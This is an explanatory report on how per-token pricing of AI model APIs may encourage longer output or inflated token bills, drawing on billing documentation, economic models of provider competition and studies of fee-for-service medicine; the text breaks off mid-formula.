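# How per-token pricing may shape the length and honesty of AI output

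## What a token bill charges for and who controls its size

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, read and write text in units called tokens, which are often pieces of words. Most people use these models in a chat application and pay a monthly subscription or nothing at all. Companies that build the models into their own software reach them through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. They usually pay a fixed price for each token the model reads and a higher one for each token it writes, regardless of what the result is worth to them. A longer answer therefore costs the buyer more and brings the seller more revenue. This incentive may make the output longer than it should be or the bills less honest.

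Up to three companies are involved in a token bill. The developer trains the model, the host runs it and charges for the tokens, and the deployer builds a product on it. One company may be all three. Anthropic trains Claude, sells it through its own API and makes the Claude chat application, but a customer can also get Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, in which case the cloud company may send the invoice. In this report, "provider" means whichever company sends the token bill.

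### The lines of the bill

OpenAI tells its customers to calculate their costs by multiplying the tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results.

Input is everything the model reads: instructions, the question, attached documents, the conversation so far, and tool results. A 10-kilobyte web page is about 2,500 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for its model Claude Opus 5.5, so reading that page costs one cent. Cached input, which the provider has kept from an earlier request and doesn't have to process again, costs $0.20 per million on the same model, a twentieth of the ordinary rate, though initially storing it for five minutes costs $5 per million. Output costs $20 per million, five times as much as input. The ratio is the same for the flagship models on OpenAI's price list.

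Providers charge the output rate for reasoning tokens as well as for the answer. Current models write these tokens as they work towards an answer, trying an approach, checking it and sometimes starting again. Google prints "including thinking tokens" beside its output prices. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, states that buyers cannot see the reasoning tokens but pay for them as output. Anthropic returns either a summary of the reasoning or an empty field, and its *Steering thinking* explains that the charge is the same in both cases because it is based on the full reasoning.

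Providers tell buyers how many output tokens were used for reasoning. The sample usage record in Anthropic's guide shows 348 output tokens, 312 of them for reasoning, and the one in OpenAI's guide shows 1,186, with 1,024 for reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes the record of a real call to an OpenAI model in which 2,624 of 2,950 output tokens were hidden. However, buyers do not have the text they would need to confirm the provider's count.

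Tools also add to the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per thousand web searches, and the pages that a search retrieves then count as input tokens. Google charges $14 per thousand after a free allowance and warns that a single request may trigger several searches, each charged separately. Even a tool that the model doesn't use adds input tokens, because its description is sent with the request. Anthropic's tools for operating a web browser, for example, add about 6,600.

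### One bill worked through

Anthropic's price list includes a worked example, an hour of coding by Claude Opus 5.5 running as an agent, which means that the model works through a task in many steps and calls tools as it goes. The session uses 50,000 input tokens, 40,000 of them cached, and 15,000 output tokens. Splitting the output roughly as in Anthropic's sample record, nine tenths reasoning, and adding four web searches gives this bill:

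| Line | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 10,000 tokens | $4 per million | $0.040 |
| Cached input | 40,000 tokens | $0.20 per million | $0.008 |
| Reasoning | 13,500 tokens | $20 per million | $0.270 |
| Visible output | 1,500 tokens | $20 per million | $0.030 |
| Web searches | 4 | $10 per thousand | $0.040 |
| Running time | 1 hour | $0.08 per hour | $0.080 |
| Total | | | $0.468 |

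About 58% of the bill is for text the buyer never sees, while the visible output accounts for three cents. If the model had written twice as much reasoning before the same reply, the total would have been 73.8 cents, and the buyer could not have told the difference from the reply.

The share is even higher for single questions. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) gathered results for models on seven benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions in subjects such as mathematics, coding and science. For each run with reasoning, they divided the cost of the reasoning tokens by the total cost of input, reasoning and visible output, at late May 2026 prices. The median share was 94.7%, and several runs passed 99%. Most prompts and many answers in these tests are short, so there is little else to pay for. An agent that keeps rereading a large body of code will have a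 lower share, as in the bill above. A high share is also no sign of waste, since Wani and colleagues found that on competition mathematics, where the share is also large, reasoning greatly improved accuracy for the tokens it used.

### Who decides how long the output is

The developer is the first to influence the size of the bill. Training determines how much a model tends to write, and the developer then chooses the default reasoning effort, a setting buyers can change to request more or less reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the default is "high" on most Claude models but "medium" on Opus 5.5 and the small model Haiku 5.5. Buyers cannot turn reasoning off on Opus 5.5. The developer also decides what counts as a token through the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

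A host that runs someone else's model has a smaller influence. It may cap the length of a response, and it can add instructions to what the buyer sends. Ordinary additions are fairly harmless. For example, Anthropic's API adds 286 tokens of instructions on Opus 5.5 whenever a request offers the model a tool. But *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could also tell the model to take as many steps as it can, and the buyer would see only a larger token count.

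The deployer writes the standing instructions and designs the agent, and here the number of steps matters more than one might expect. If each step's output stays in the conversation, the model reads it again at every later step. Wani and colleagues put the input at step *k* at roughly

*I*ₖ = *I*₀ + *G*₁ + … + *G*ₖ₋₁,

where *I*₀ is the starting prompt and *G*ⱼ the tokens that the model wrote at step *j*. Take a starting prompt of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 new tokens a step. Over twenty steps the model writes 20,000 tokens and reads 290,000. On Opus 5.5 without caching, the reading costs $1.16 and the writing $0.40. With caching throughout, the reading falls to about $0.17. So a deployer who forgets to turn caching on, or who splits a job into more steps than it needs, can enlarge a bill more than a wordy model does.

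The remaining party is the buyer, who may be the deployer or the deployer's customer. Whoever calls the API can lower the effort setting, ask for brevity in the prompt and set a hard limit on output. These controls are less precise than they appear. Anthropic describes effort as a signal rather than a budget, and on its Fable 5.2 model the setting barely changes the length of the visible reply. Asking that model to answer without deliberating does not reliably reduce its reasoning. The hard limit is enforced, but it covers one request rather than a whole agent session. OpenAI also warns that a model may use up the allowance on reasoning, in which case the buyer pays for the tokens and receives no visible answer.

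The four parties do not all want the same output length, and what each wants depends on how the buyer pays. The table covers the case of one extra token that does not improve the result, and it omits, for now, the chance that the buyer notices and leaves.

| Party | Buyer pays by the token | Buyer pays by subscription | Buyer pays by result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Gains, directly or through a share of the host's revenue | Loses if it also runs the model | Loses if it also runs the model |
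| Host | Gains the price less the cost of computing | Loses the cost of computing | Loses the cost of computing |
| Deployer | Gains if it resells tokens at a mark-up | Loses, if it pays a provider by the token | Loses, if it pays a provider by the token |
| Buyer | Loses the price | Loses part of a usage allowance | Loses only time |

Anthropic measures the usage limits of its chat application in tokens, so reasoning and tool use consume a subscriber's allowance even though the monthly price doesn't change.

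Ignoring customers who leave is a large omission. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as trained to finish tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries, and Anthropic lowered the default setting from "high" on Opus 5 to "medium" on Opus 5.5, which affected every customer who had never changed it. Companies that only wanted to get the most tokens out of each request would be unlikely to do either. This evidence comes from the sellers' own documents, and shorter answers also free computing capacity for other customers, but it is enough to show that the first column of the table covers only part of what a seller considers.

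### Why the buyer cannot easily check

Economists have two terms for the buyer's difficulty, and a car repair illustrates both. A mechanic fixes a driver's squealing brakes by fitting new pads and discs, and charges for four hours of labour. The driver was not in the workshop and cannot know whether the job took four hours or two. This is moral hazard, where one party can act at another's expense because the other cannot observe what it does. The driver also cannot tell whether the old discs would have lasted another year, even though the brakes now work. That makes the repair a credence good, a service whose seller knows better than the buyer how much of it was necessary, even after delivery.

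Reasoning tokens have both features. The buyer does not see the model produce them, and cannot tell from a correct answer that took 13,500 tokens whether 3,000 would have been enough. Publishing the full reasoning would help a lot with the first problem but less with the second. Unlike the driver, the API buyer can run the same job again at a lower effort setting for a few cents.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) treats AI sold as a service as a credence good, which it defines somewhat more broadly than usual as any service whose quality or quantity buyers find hard to verify. It cites carmakers' falsified emissions data as a case of a heavily regulated industry exploiting what its customers could not see, and adds that small AI providers, a growing part of the market, have less reputation to lose. The emissions case is a reason to look closely at AI billing, but it is not evidence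 about any particular AI provider.

### How a bill grows, and what would prove it

Suppose the invoice for the coding session above had listed 20,000 output tokens instead of 15,000. The extra 5,000 would have cost ten cents, and they could have ended up on the invoice in three ways.

The provider may have billed for tokens that the model never produced, which is misreporting, a false statement about quantity. Or the model may have produced all 5,000 tokens while repeating a settled point or calling a tool to fetch what it already had. This is padding, and the count is accurate. Sun and colleagues treat both as forms of "token inflation", but the distinction matters to anyone disputing a bill, because an audit of the token count will catch misreporting but not padding.

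Or the extra work may have helped, only not by enough. If additional reasoning costs *c* and raises the chance of a correct result by Δ*p*, and a correct result is worth *V* to the buyer, then the reasoning pays for itself when

Δ*p* × *V* > *c*.

Wani and colleagues report that raising OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from its "high" effort setting to "xhigh" improved accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, by 0.3 percentage points, which is less than one question. Their efficiency scores imply that it took about 1.7 times as many tokens. If the extra tokens cost ten cents a question, the higher setting is worth buying only if a correct answer is worth more than about $33. That may be a low price for a correct check on a drug dose, but it is far too much for sorting a customer email correctly. Only the buyer knows the value of a correct answer (*V*), so an honest provider with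 a well-trained model can still sell far too much reasoning to some of its customers.

People who argue about token pricing also tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that an incentive to lengthen output exists. A price above the cost of producing the token is enough to establish this, at least for a single request. The second is that someone could act on the incentive without the buyer finding out, which requires a workable method and the absence of a check. Most of the research on token billing so far makes this second claim. For example, Sun and colleagues describe what a provider could do with hidden operations, but do not accuse any provider of having done it. The third claim is that someone has acted on the incentive, which requires records of conduct and some reason to think that revenue was the motive.

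A developer can change the size of a bill without changing the price per token, by changing the tokenizer. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Pricing* states that Claude models from version 4.7 onwards use a new tokenizer, which produces approximately 30% more tokens from the same text. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 have the same price per token, so the same document costs about 30% more as input on Opus 4.7. Anthropic had both the incentive and the means to increase the bill, but it announced the change openly and gives better performance as its reason. A price list cannot show whether revenue played a part. Opus 5.5 has since lowered the input price from $5 to $4 per million tokens, so the same document now costs about 4% more than it did on Opus 4.6.

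## Working out when a longer answer pays the provider

The provider earns the price of each extra token minus the cost of computing it, but customers who find their bills too high may leave. A simple calculation, using illustrative figures rather than any company's real costs, shows how many would have to leave before padding answers lost money.

Suppose a provider charges $15 per million output tokens and spends $6 on computing them. An answer of 2,000 tokens then earns it $0.018, and the same answer padded to 3,000 tokens earns $0.027. A thousand queries bring in a profit of $18 without padding. With padding, 667 queries bring in the same amount, so padding by half pays unless more than a third of the queries go elsewhere. More generally, a provider that pads its answers by a share *g* and loses a share *d* of its queries comes out ahead if

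(1 + *g*) × (1 − *d*) > 1, which means *d* < *g* / (1 + *g*).

Padding every answer by 10% earns the provider more as long as it loses fewer than 9.1% of its queries, and doubling every answer's length does so as long as it loses fewer than half.

The $9 margin doesn't appear in the formula. A provider with thin margins earns less from padding, but padding still pays until it loses the same share of its queries. The gain disappears only when the price equals the cost of computing one more token. The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes this as the efficient price, but adds that profit-maximising firms typically use schemes in which the average price per token depends on how much a customer buys.

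The actual limit is probably lower than the formula gives, because a provider that loses a customer loses more than the profit on output tokens. If the provider also earned $0.009 on each query's input, padding the output by half would raise the profit per query from $0.027 to $0.036, and total profit would rise only if the provider lost less than a quarter of its queries. A customer who leaves may also take away other work that the provider never padded.

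### Full chips and slow answers

The calculation assumes that the provider can always produce another token for $6 per million. When chips are idle, another token costs less than that, because the provider has already paid for the hardware. Du notes in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, that the cost of a token falls as the chips get busier, until the provider runs out of hardware.

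Once demand reaches capacity, a padded token displaces one that the provider could have sold to somebody else. Suppose the chips can produce 3 billion output tokens a day and customers want all of them. The provider can sell 1.5 million answers of 2,000 tokens or 1 million answers of 3,000, and its profit is $27,000 either way. If it sells the longer answers, half a million queries go unanswered or to a competitor. The provider would do better to raise its price.

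The incentive to pad is therefore strongest when demand is low, and may change between day and night. Outsiders can see little of this variation. Anthropic limits how many tokens a customer can use in a given time, which suggests that capacity is sometimes short, though such limits also guard against abuse. When it launched Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic raised the limits to allow for the extra tokens that higher effort settings use.

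Padding also makes answers slower. At 100 tokens a second, the padded answer takes 30 seconds instead of 20. This matters most to hosts of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that the listed prices of many such models cluster near an official reference price, while speed varies widely from host to host. Where prices hardly differ, speed is one of the few ways a host can stand out, and a host that padded its answers would give up that advantage. A customer who runs a large job overnight may not notice the delay, though.

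### A market in which the winner does too much work

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) models the customer's choice and the provider's profit together. Test-time compute is the computing an AI model does while it answers. It increases when the AI model reasons for longer, or generates several answers and chooses the best. In the paper's analysis, the extra computing usually improves the answer, so it isn't padding, but the improvement may be worth less than it costs.

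Several providers compete for a task, such as a hospital's stream of diagnostic questions. Each picks a compute level θ from a fixed list. At that level provider *i* delivers answers of average quality *q*ᵢ, measured in dollars, charges *p*ᵢ and spends *c*ᵢ. The buyer gains *V*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ from each query. If *s*ᵢ is the provider's share of the market, its average profit is

*U*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ × (*p*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ).

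The combined value of a query to the buyer and provider is *q*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ, because the price is only a transfer between them.

Artola Velasco and colleagues consider two ways in which buyers might choose. Perfectly rational buyers all go to the provider with the highest *V*ᵢ. Boundedly rational buyers make mistakes, and provider *i* gets the share

*s*ᵢ = exp(β*V*ᵢ) / [exp(β*V*₀) + exp(β*V*₁) + … + exp(β*V*ₙ)],

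where *V*₀ is the value of using no provider at all. The number β measures how closely buyers follow value. Near zero they choose almost at random, and as β grows they approach perfect rationality.

The argument then depends on one assumption, that profit per query rises with the compute level. The paper's example has two providers, each charging 25% more than its costs, and a buyer who values a percentage point of accuracy at $0.02.

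| Provider and compute | Accuracy | Worth to buyer | Cost | Price | Buyer's gain | Profit | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | 70% | $1.40 | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 | $1.15 |
| 1, high | 90% | $1.80 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| 2, low | 50% | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.125 | $0.50 |
| 2, high | 95% | $1.90 | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

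Provider 2 can offer the buyer at most $0.375. Provider 1 offers more than that at either compute level, so it wins the customer either way and picks high compute, which earns it four times as much as low compute would. The extra 20 points of accuracy are worth $0.40 to the buyer but cost almost $0.94. Provider 1 gains about 19 cents, the buyer loses about 54 cents, and total value falls by 35 cents.

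The outcome changes little when buyers make mistakes. If β is 2 per dollar and doing without an answer is worth nothing, switching to high compute cuts provider 1's market share from 74% to 49% but raises its average profit from 4.6 to 12.3 cents. High compute quadruples the profit on each query, so *g* is 3 in the break-even formula, and provider 1 could lose up to three quarters of its customers before the switch reduced its average profit.

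Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that the market always has at least one Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no provider can gain by changing its own choice alone. They also prove that providers who keep making profitable changes one at a time will reach an equilibrium. To show this, they construct a single number for the whole market that rises with every profitable change. The number must eventually stop rising because the providers have only finitely many combinations of compute levels to choose from. If buyers are perfectly rational, the provider able to offer them the most value serves everybody, at the highest compute level that still beats the best offer any rival could make. The same is true if buyers make mistakes but β is large enough.

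This result depends heavily on the model's fixed token price. If provider 1 could set a separate price for this task, it could stay at low compute, charge just under $1.025, still beat provider 2 and earn about $0.77. High compute would earn it at most about $0.42. A provider free to set its price would therefore choose the efficient amount of work, though the buyer would be worse off. But posted token prices are generally the same for every task, while the amount of reasoning can vary, so a provider can use extra compute to charge more where rivals are weak.

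The assumption about profit fails when the chips are running at full capacity. High compute costs provider 1 four times as much as low compute. If it also takes four times as much chip time, provider 1 could use that time to answer four queries at the low level instead and earn the same $0.25.

### How much value the simulated markets lost

To estimate the loss, Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated two markets with small open-weight models. In one, nine providers each ran a different Llama or Qwen model and chose how many answers to generate for each question, from 1 to 64. A scoring model then picked the best answer. In the other, three providers ran small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. These models had no effort setting, so the researchers generated 32 answers to each question and sorted them by reasoning length into five groups, which served as compute levels. The main results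 are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with each percentage point of accuracy worth $0.008 to the buyer.

In the first market, the best achievable total value was 1.19 times the value at equilibrium, which is where the paper gets its headline figure of up to 19% inefficiency. The market therefore lost 16% of the value it could have produced. In the market for reasoning models, the inefficiency was only about 0.6%.

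The smaller figure comes from the case closer to what API buyers pay for today. It may be too low for commercial models, because the five groups captured only the natural variation in length and gave the providers few options. The larger figure depends on providers generating many complete answers to one question, and most token bills don't grow that way. In both markets the researchers took prices from a public list and assumed that providers charged 25% above cost. A constant mark-up makes profit rise with every extra token, so the simulations measure the damage if longer answers are more profitable but cannot test whether they are.

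### Paying the winner through an auction

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose replacing token prices with a reverse second-price auction. A buyer gives a platform some sample queries. Each provider then bids a quality, valued in dollars, and a price. The platform awards the task to the provider whose quality exceeds its price by the most. The buyer pays the value of the winner's quality minus the difference between the runner-up's quality and price.

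Since the winner's own price doesn't affect this payment, a provider's best strategy is to bid its true cost and choose the compute level with the highest total value. In the two-provider example, provider 1 would bid $0.25 for low compute, offering the buyer a gain of $1.15, and provider 2 would offer a gain of $0.50. The buyer would pay $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90. The total value rises from $0.80 to $1.15, but provider 1 takes $0.65 of it and the buyer keeps $0.50, five cents less than under token pricing.

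In the simulations buyers did gain. The amounts below are in thousandths of a dollar per query.

| | Several answers, token pricing | Several answers, auction | Reasoning, token pricing | Reasoning, auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute level | 16 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Price | 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Buyer's gain | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Provider's profit | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Total value | 5.8 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

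Where providers chose the number of answers, the auction cut that number from 16 to 2 and raised the buyer's gain by 29%. For the reasoning models, the compute level stayed the same, the price rose by two thirds and the provider's profit tripled. Buyers were still 2.8% better off because the auction sent all of them to the best provider, not because the reasoning was shorter.

Nobody has yet tried the auction with real providers. The platform would have to check the quality of the answers, which is feasible for code that can be tested but much harder for a strategy memo. It would also have to make sure the winner didn't swap in a cheaper model afterwards. Artola Velasco and colleagues add that providers could collude over their bids, and that those who expect to earn less might stay away unless the platform attracted enough buyers.

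### Whether competition is enough

In the two-provider example, a slightly better rival would solve the problem. If provider 2 reached 60% accuracy at low compute instead of 50%, it would offer the buyer a gain of $0.575. Provider 1 would lose with its high-compute offer of $0.55 and would have to switch to low compute. A buyer's protection therefore depends on how well the second-best provider does the buyer's task, and many weak rivals would not help.

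Competition among AI providers has grown. Du measures it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the companies' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. Token prices have also fallen. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI announced cuts of 80% for its cheapest model of the time, Luna, and 20% for the mid-priced Terra. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks.

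Cuts in the price of a token discourage padding only if buyers also watch how many tokens they use. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well token prices predict what a job costs. They gave the same questions to eight models from five companies, compared the models in pairs, and counted a reversal whenever the model with the lower listed price cost more to use. The first version of the study, from March 2026, found reversals in 55 of 252 comparisons (22%) across nine tasks. The revised version, from May, added agent tasks, in which models can also differ in how many steps they take, and found reversals in about one in three of 336 comparisons.

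In the March version, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a listed price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, counting input and output prices together, yet cost 22% more over all the tasks. On one competition problem about a lottery, both models answered correctly in under 600 visible tokens, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills without charging for reasoning tokens, the average number of such reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

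The most extreme reversal, a 28-fold difference between Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, is not a fair comparison, because Haiku ran with its reasoning turned off. Among models with reasoning turned on, the largest gap the study highlights is about sixfold. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, points out two further limits: Chen and colleagues ran each model at a single reasoning setting, and they analysed cost separately from answer quality. A reversal is not evidence of padding, since a model with a lower token price may need more tokens to solve the same problem. But it does mean that buyers who choose by token price will often pick the model that costs more to use. A provider can attract these buyers with a low token price and recover the money through longer output or an overstated token count.

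Bills also vary too much for buyers to spot modest padding by eye. Chen and colleagues gave three models the same competition problems six times each. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and in one case 9.7 times as many. With the typical variation they found, a buyer would need to run the same question about 65 times both before and after a change to detect a 10% increase in reasoning with reasonable confidence. By the break-even calculation, padding by 10% pays unless the provider loses at least 9.1% of its queries, and few customers will leave over an increase they cannot see.

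### Advertising the cost of a task

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both began encouraging buyers to compare something other than token prices. In *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, recommends cost per completed task, which is the full cost of the work, including staff time, human review and retries, divided by the number of tasks that met the required standard. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* makes the same case, on the grounds that "customers do not buy tokens for their own sake".

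OpenAI has also advertised its models this way. Friar reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% on a set of long software tasks, against 69.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at an estimated 36% lower API cost. OpenAI Global Affairs' *From Capability to Utility* estimates that Luna cost nearly 99% less per task than Fable 5 on a test of professional work. Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, said in an interview that token cost is only a proxy and that the actual cost of completing a task is a better one for any business. 张 reports the remark in *OpenAI、Anthropic推出新指标*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

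Both companies had a commercial reason to shift attention from token prices to the price of completing a task. Competitors such as Meta and SpaceX were undercutting them on token prices, and a comparison by task favours an expensive model that needs few tokens or few attempts. Even so, 张 reports that their models were still the most expensive on the market when measured by task, with Fable 5 at the top. The article also quotes Rayan Krishnan, head of the testing company Vals AI, who warns that AI companies often publish results from internal benchmarks, which rules out a true like-for-like comparison.

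Even so, advertising a low cost per task weakens the incentive to pad, because every wasted token worsens the advertised figure. This gives OpenAI a reason to train its models to use fewer tokens, as it says it does. Google offers two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, at the same token price, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes its promise that Argon will use fewer tokens per turn. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. If token revenue were the main influence on length, one would expect closed models to use more, because their developers earn money from all use of them, while other companies can host an open-weight model without paying its developer for each token.

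A provider can still do well on the advertised tasks and run up high bills on others. In the March study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 cost $6.19 on a set of competition mathematics problems and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $9.45. On a large set of short factual questions, GPT-5.2 cost more, at $68.67 to Opus's $41.23. A buyer therefore has to measure cost per task on its own work.

The model with the lowest cost per completed task isn't always the best buy either. Moon gave 30 competition problems to several models. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of them at 2.5 cents per correct answer, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents. Using Fable for the whole set cost $5.78 more, or $2.89 for each of the two extra correct answers. With only 30 problems, a difference of two could easily be chance. If the difference held up, Fable would be the better choice for a buyer who values a correct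 answer at $5, even though its cost per correct answer is almost nine times Terra's.

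## What fee-for-service medicine shows about paying for volume

Medical care is a credence good, and many doctors earn a fee for each consultation, test or operation, an arrangement called fee-for-service. Health economists have therefore spent decades studying how much extra work sellers do when extra work pays, which a break-even calculation can't show. Governments and insurers have sometimes changed how they pay doctors in one city but not in the next, which let researchers compare the two.

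The worry is supplier-induced demand, meaning care that a patient accepts on a doctor's advice but would decline if she knew what the doctor knows. For example, a surgeon induces demand when a patient with a sore knee agrees to a recommended operation but would have chosen physiotherapy if she had known everything the surgeon knew.

### Why more care does not prove inducement

Suppose one town has twice as many heart specialists per head as another and 40% more heart procedures. The specialists may be creating work for themselves, but they may also have settled there because the residents are older and sicker. Or patients in the other town may wait months for procedures they need, and having more specialists improves access.

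Patients also ask for more when somebody else pays. Medicare, the federal programme that insures nearly all Americans over 65, left its patients with 15.6% of the cost of their care in 2003, and private insurance paid part of that (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014, *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*). These patients have little reason to refuse a scan that might help.

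Differences between doctors on different kinds of pay may not be caused by the pay itself. Doctors who like a busy practice may seek out fee-for-service work, and healthy patients may prefer cheaper prepaid plans. Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011), in *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, add that many reforms change several things at once. American prepaid plans, for instance, paid doctors differently and also placed them under tighter administrative control.

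Even the direction of the effect is debatable. A doctor who aims for a certain income will do more work when the fee falls and less when it rises. For years, American budget forecasters assumed that doctors would recover 30 to 50% of the income lost to any fee cut by increasing volume.

Comparing patients who are doctors with other patients is one way to isolate the effect of medical knowledge. American physicians who give birth are about 10% less likely to have a caesarean section than comparable mothers, and their choice of hospital and doctor explains only a quarter of the gap. The hospital's financial incentives affect how often other mothers have the operation, but hardly change the rate among physician mothers.

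### Two trials with children's doctors

Randomly assigning doctors to a type of pay keeps their own preferences from skewing the comparison. The best-known trial is Hickson and colleagues' *Physician Reimbursement by Salary or Fee-for-Service* (1987), which followed 18 trainee paediatricians for nine months. Ten received a salary and eight received a fee for each visit. The fee group averaged 1.42 well-child check-ups per enrolled child, compared with 0.99 in the salaried group.

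Some of those check-ups were unnecessary by the profession's own standard, since the fee group exceeded the recommended number of visits more often. But the fee group's patients were also more likely to see their own doctor, and the salaried doctors' patients made 83% more emergency visits, according to SUPPORT Summaries' *Does how primary care physicians are paid impact on their behaviour?* (2009), which summarizes a systematic review. The number of visits for illness barely differed. The study had only 18 trainees, so a few unusual doctors could have produced much of the difference. The salaried doctors also had 27% more patients each, which may itself have left them less time per child.

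A second trial, also described by SUPPORT Summaries, shows that the size of the fee also matters. It divided 80 paediatricians into three groups for six months. One group kept an old, low fee for each service, another got a new, higher fee, and the third received capitation, a fixed payment per patient however much care the doctor gives. Compared with children in the low-fee group, those in the high-fee group made 0.8 to 0.9 more visits a year, and those in the capitation group made 0.5 to 0.6 more.

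The doctors on the low fee saw their patients least often. A fee encourages volume only if it more than covers the doctor's expenses and time, and a lower fee encourages doctors to do less. Even so, the capitation group followed the recommended schedule of visits least closely, by 8 to 12%. The reviewers rated this evidence very low in quality.

### Copenhagen puts a price on tests

Until October 1987, general practitioners in the city of Copenhagen earned most of their income from capitation. The city then switched to a system in which about half came from capitation and half from fees, including fees for particular tests and treatments. Doctors in the surrounding county had worked under that system for years and served as a comparison.

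For *Changing remuneration systems* (1990), Krasnik, Groenewegen and colleagues recorded a week's work in March 1987, before the change, and again in March and November 1988. The table sets the first week at 100 and adjusts for the number of registered patients.

| | City, March 1988 | County, March 1988 | City, November 1988 | County, November 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts with patients | 111.7 | 106.0 | 104.2 | 104.0 |
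| Diagnostic services | 138.1 | 105.3 | 159.5 | 107.6 |
| Treatments | 194.6 | 106.0 | 194.8 | 115.0 |

By the second autumn, city doctors saw patients no more often than the county trend would suggest, but they had changed what they did during a visit. Relative to that trend, they performed 48% more of the tests and 69% more of the treatments that now carried a fee.

Not all of this was waste. Referrals earned the doctors nothing, and they fell by 23% to specialists and 32% to hospitals. A general practitioner who removes a wart instead of sending the patient to a dermatologist does more work herself, but the dermatologist does less and the patient is spared a second appointment. Krasnik and colleagues suspected that some doctors were working towards a target income, since the doctors did not keep increasing every service that paid.

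The doctors were partly self-selected. Of 265 in the city, 130 agreed to take part, and the final comparison covers 71 who kept complete records. The estimated rise in treatments is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 149%.

*Introducing fees for services with professional uncertainty*, a later analysis by Flierman and Groenewegen (1992), examined why some services grew so much more than others. Of the 19 services it compared, 18 grew faster in the city than in the county. The difference was 5% for cervical smears but 585% for blood glucose tests. The glucose percentage is so large because city doctors started with very few tests, going from 0.04 a week per 1,000 patients to 0.29.

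Flierman and Groenewegen suspected that doctors increased services most where the profession had no settled view on when a service was appropriate. To measure agreement, they calculated how well a doctor's diagnoses predicted how often he performed each service. If every doctor followed the same rule, the diagnoses would account for all the variation and the score would be 1. Cervical smears scored 0.48, and immobilising bandages for joints scored 0.01. Use of these bandages rose by 194% in the city and 21% in the county.

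Across the 11 services they could score, those with lower agreement tended to grow faster (rank correlation −0.65). Among the eight whose growth was individually significant, the correlation was −0.57, which could be due to chance. They also measured agreement a year after the fees began, so the fees themselves may have loosened the doctors' habits.

### What happened when Medicare redrew its map

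Clemens and Gottlieb studied a much larger group of doctors, though a much smaller change in pay. Medicare sets the fee for a service by multiplying three numbers:

fee = national rate × units of work × local cost factor.

At the 2005 rate of $37.90, a service worth two units paid $72.01 in an area with a local factor of 0.95. In an area with a factor of 0.97, it paid $73.52, about 2% more for the same work.

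In 1997 Medicare merged its 210 payment areas into 89 and applied a single fee adjustment factor within each new area. A county's fees could rise or fall because of the neighbours it joined, even if nothing had changed for its doctors or patients. Fees tended to rise in rural areas and fall in cities, so Clemens and Gottlieb compared similar counties and allowed for separate urban and rural trends.

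The study found that a 2% rise in fees led to about 3% more care per patient. The response took time to build. For each 1% rise in fees, care rose by 0.8% in the first two years, 2.0% in the next two and 1.5% from 2001 to 2005. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 3.5% for the middle period and from slightly below zero to 3.2% for the last. The number of patients treated did not change, and nearly all the increase came from more intensive services.

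Elective procedures such as cataract removal and joint replacement made up about a third of all care but two thirds of the response to fee changes. For those procedures, a 1% rise in fees led to roughly 4% more care. Cancer treatment, dialysis and the repair of broken hips responded much less.

Clemens and Gottlieb explain this with a model in which doctors care about income and about their patients. In simplified form, a doctor keeps adding services until

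(*r* − *c*) + *αb* = *e*.

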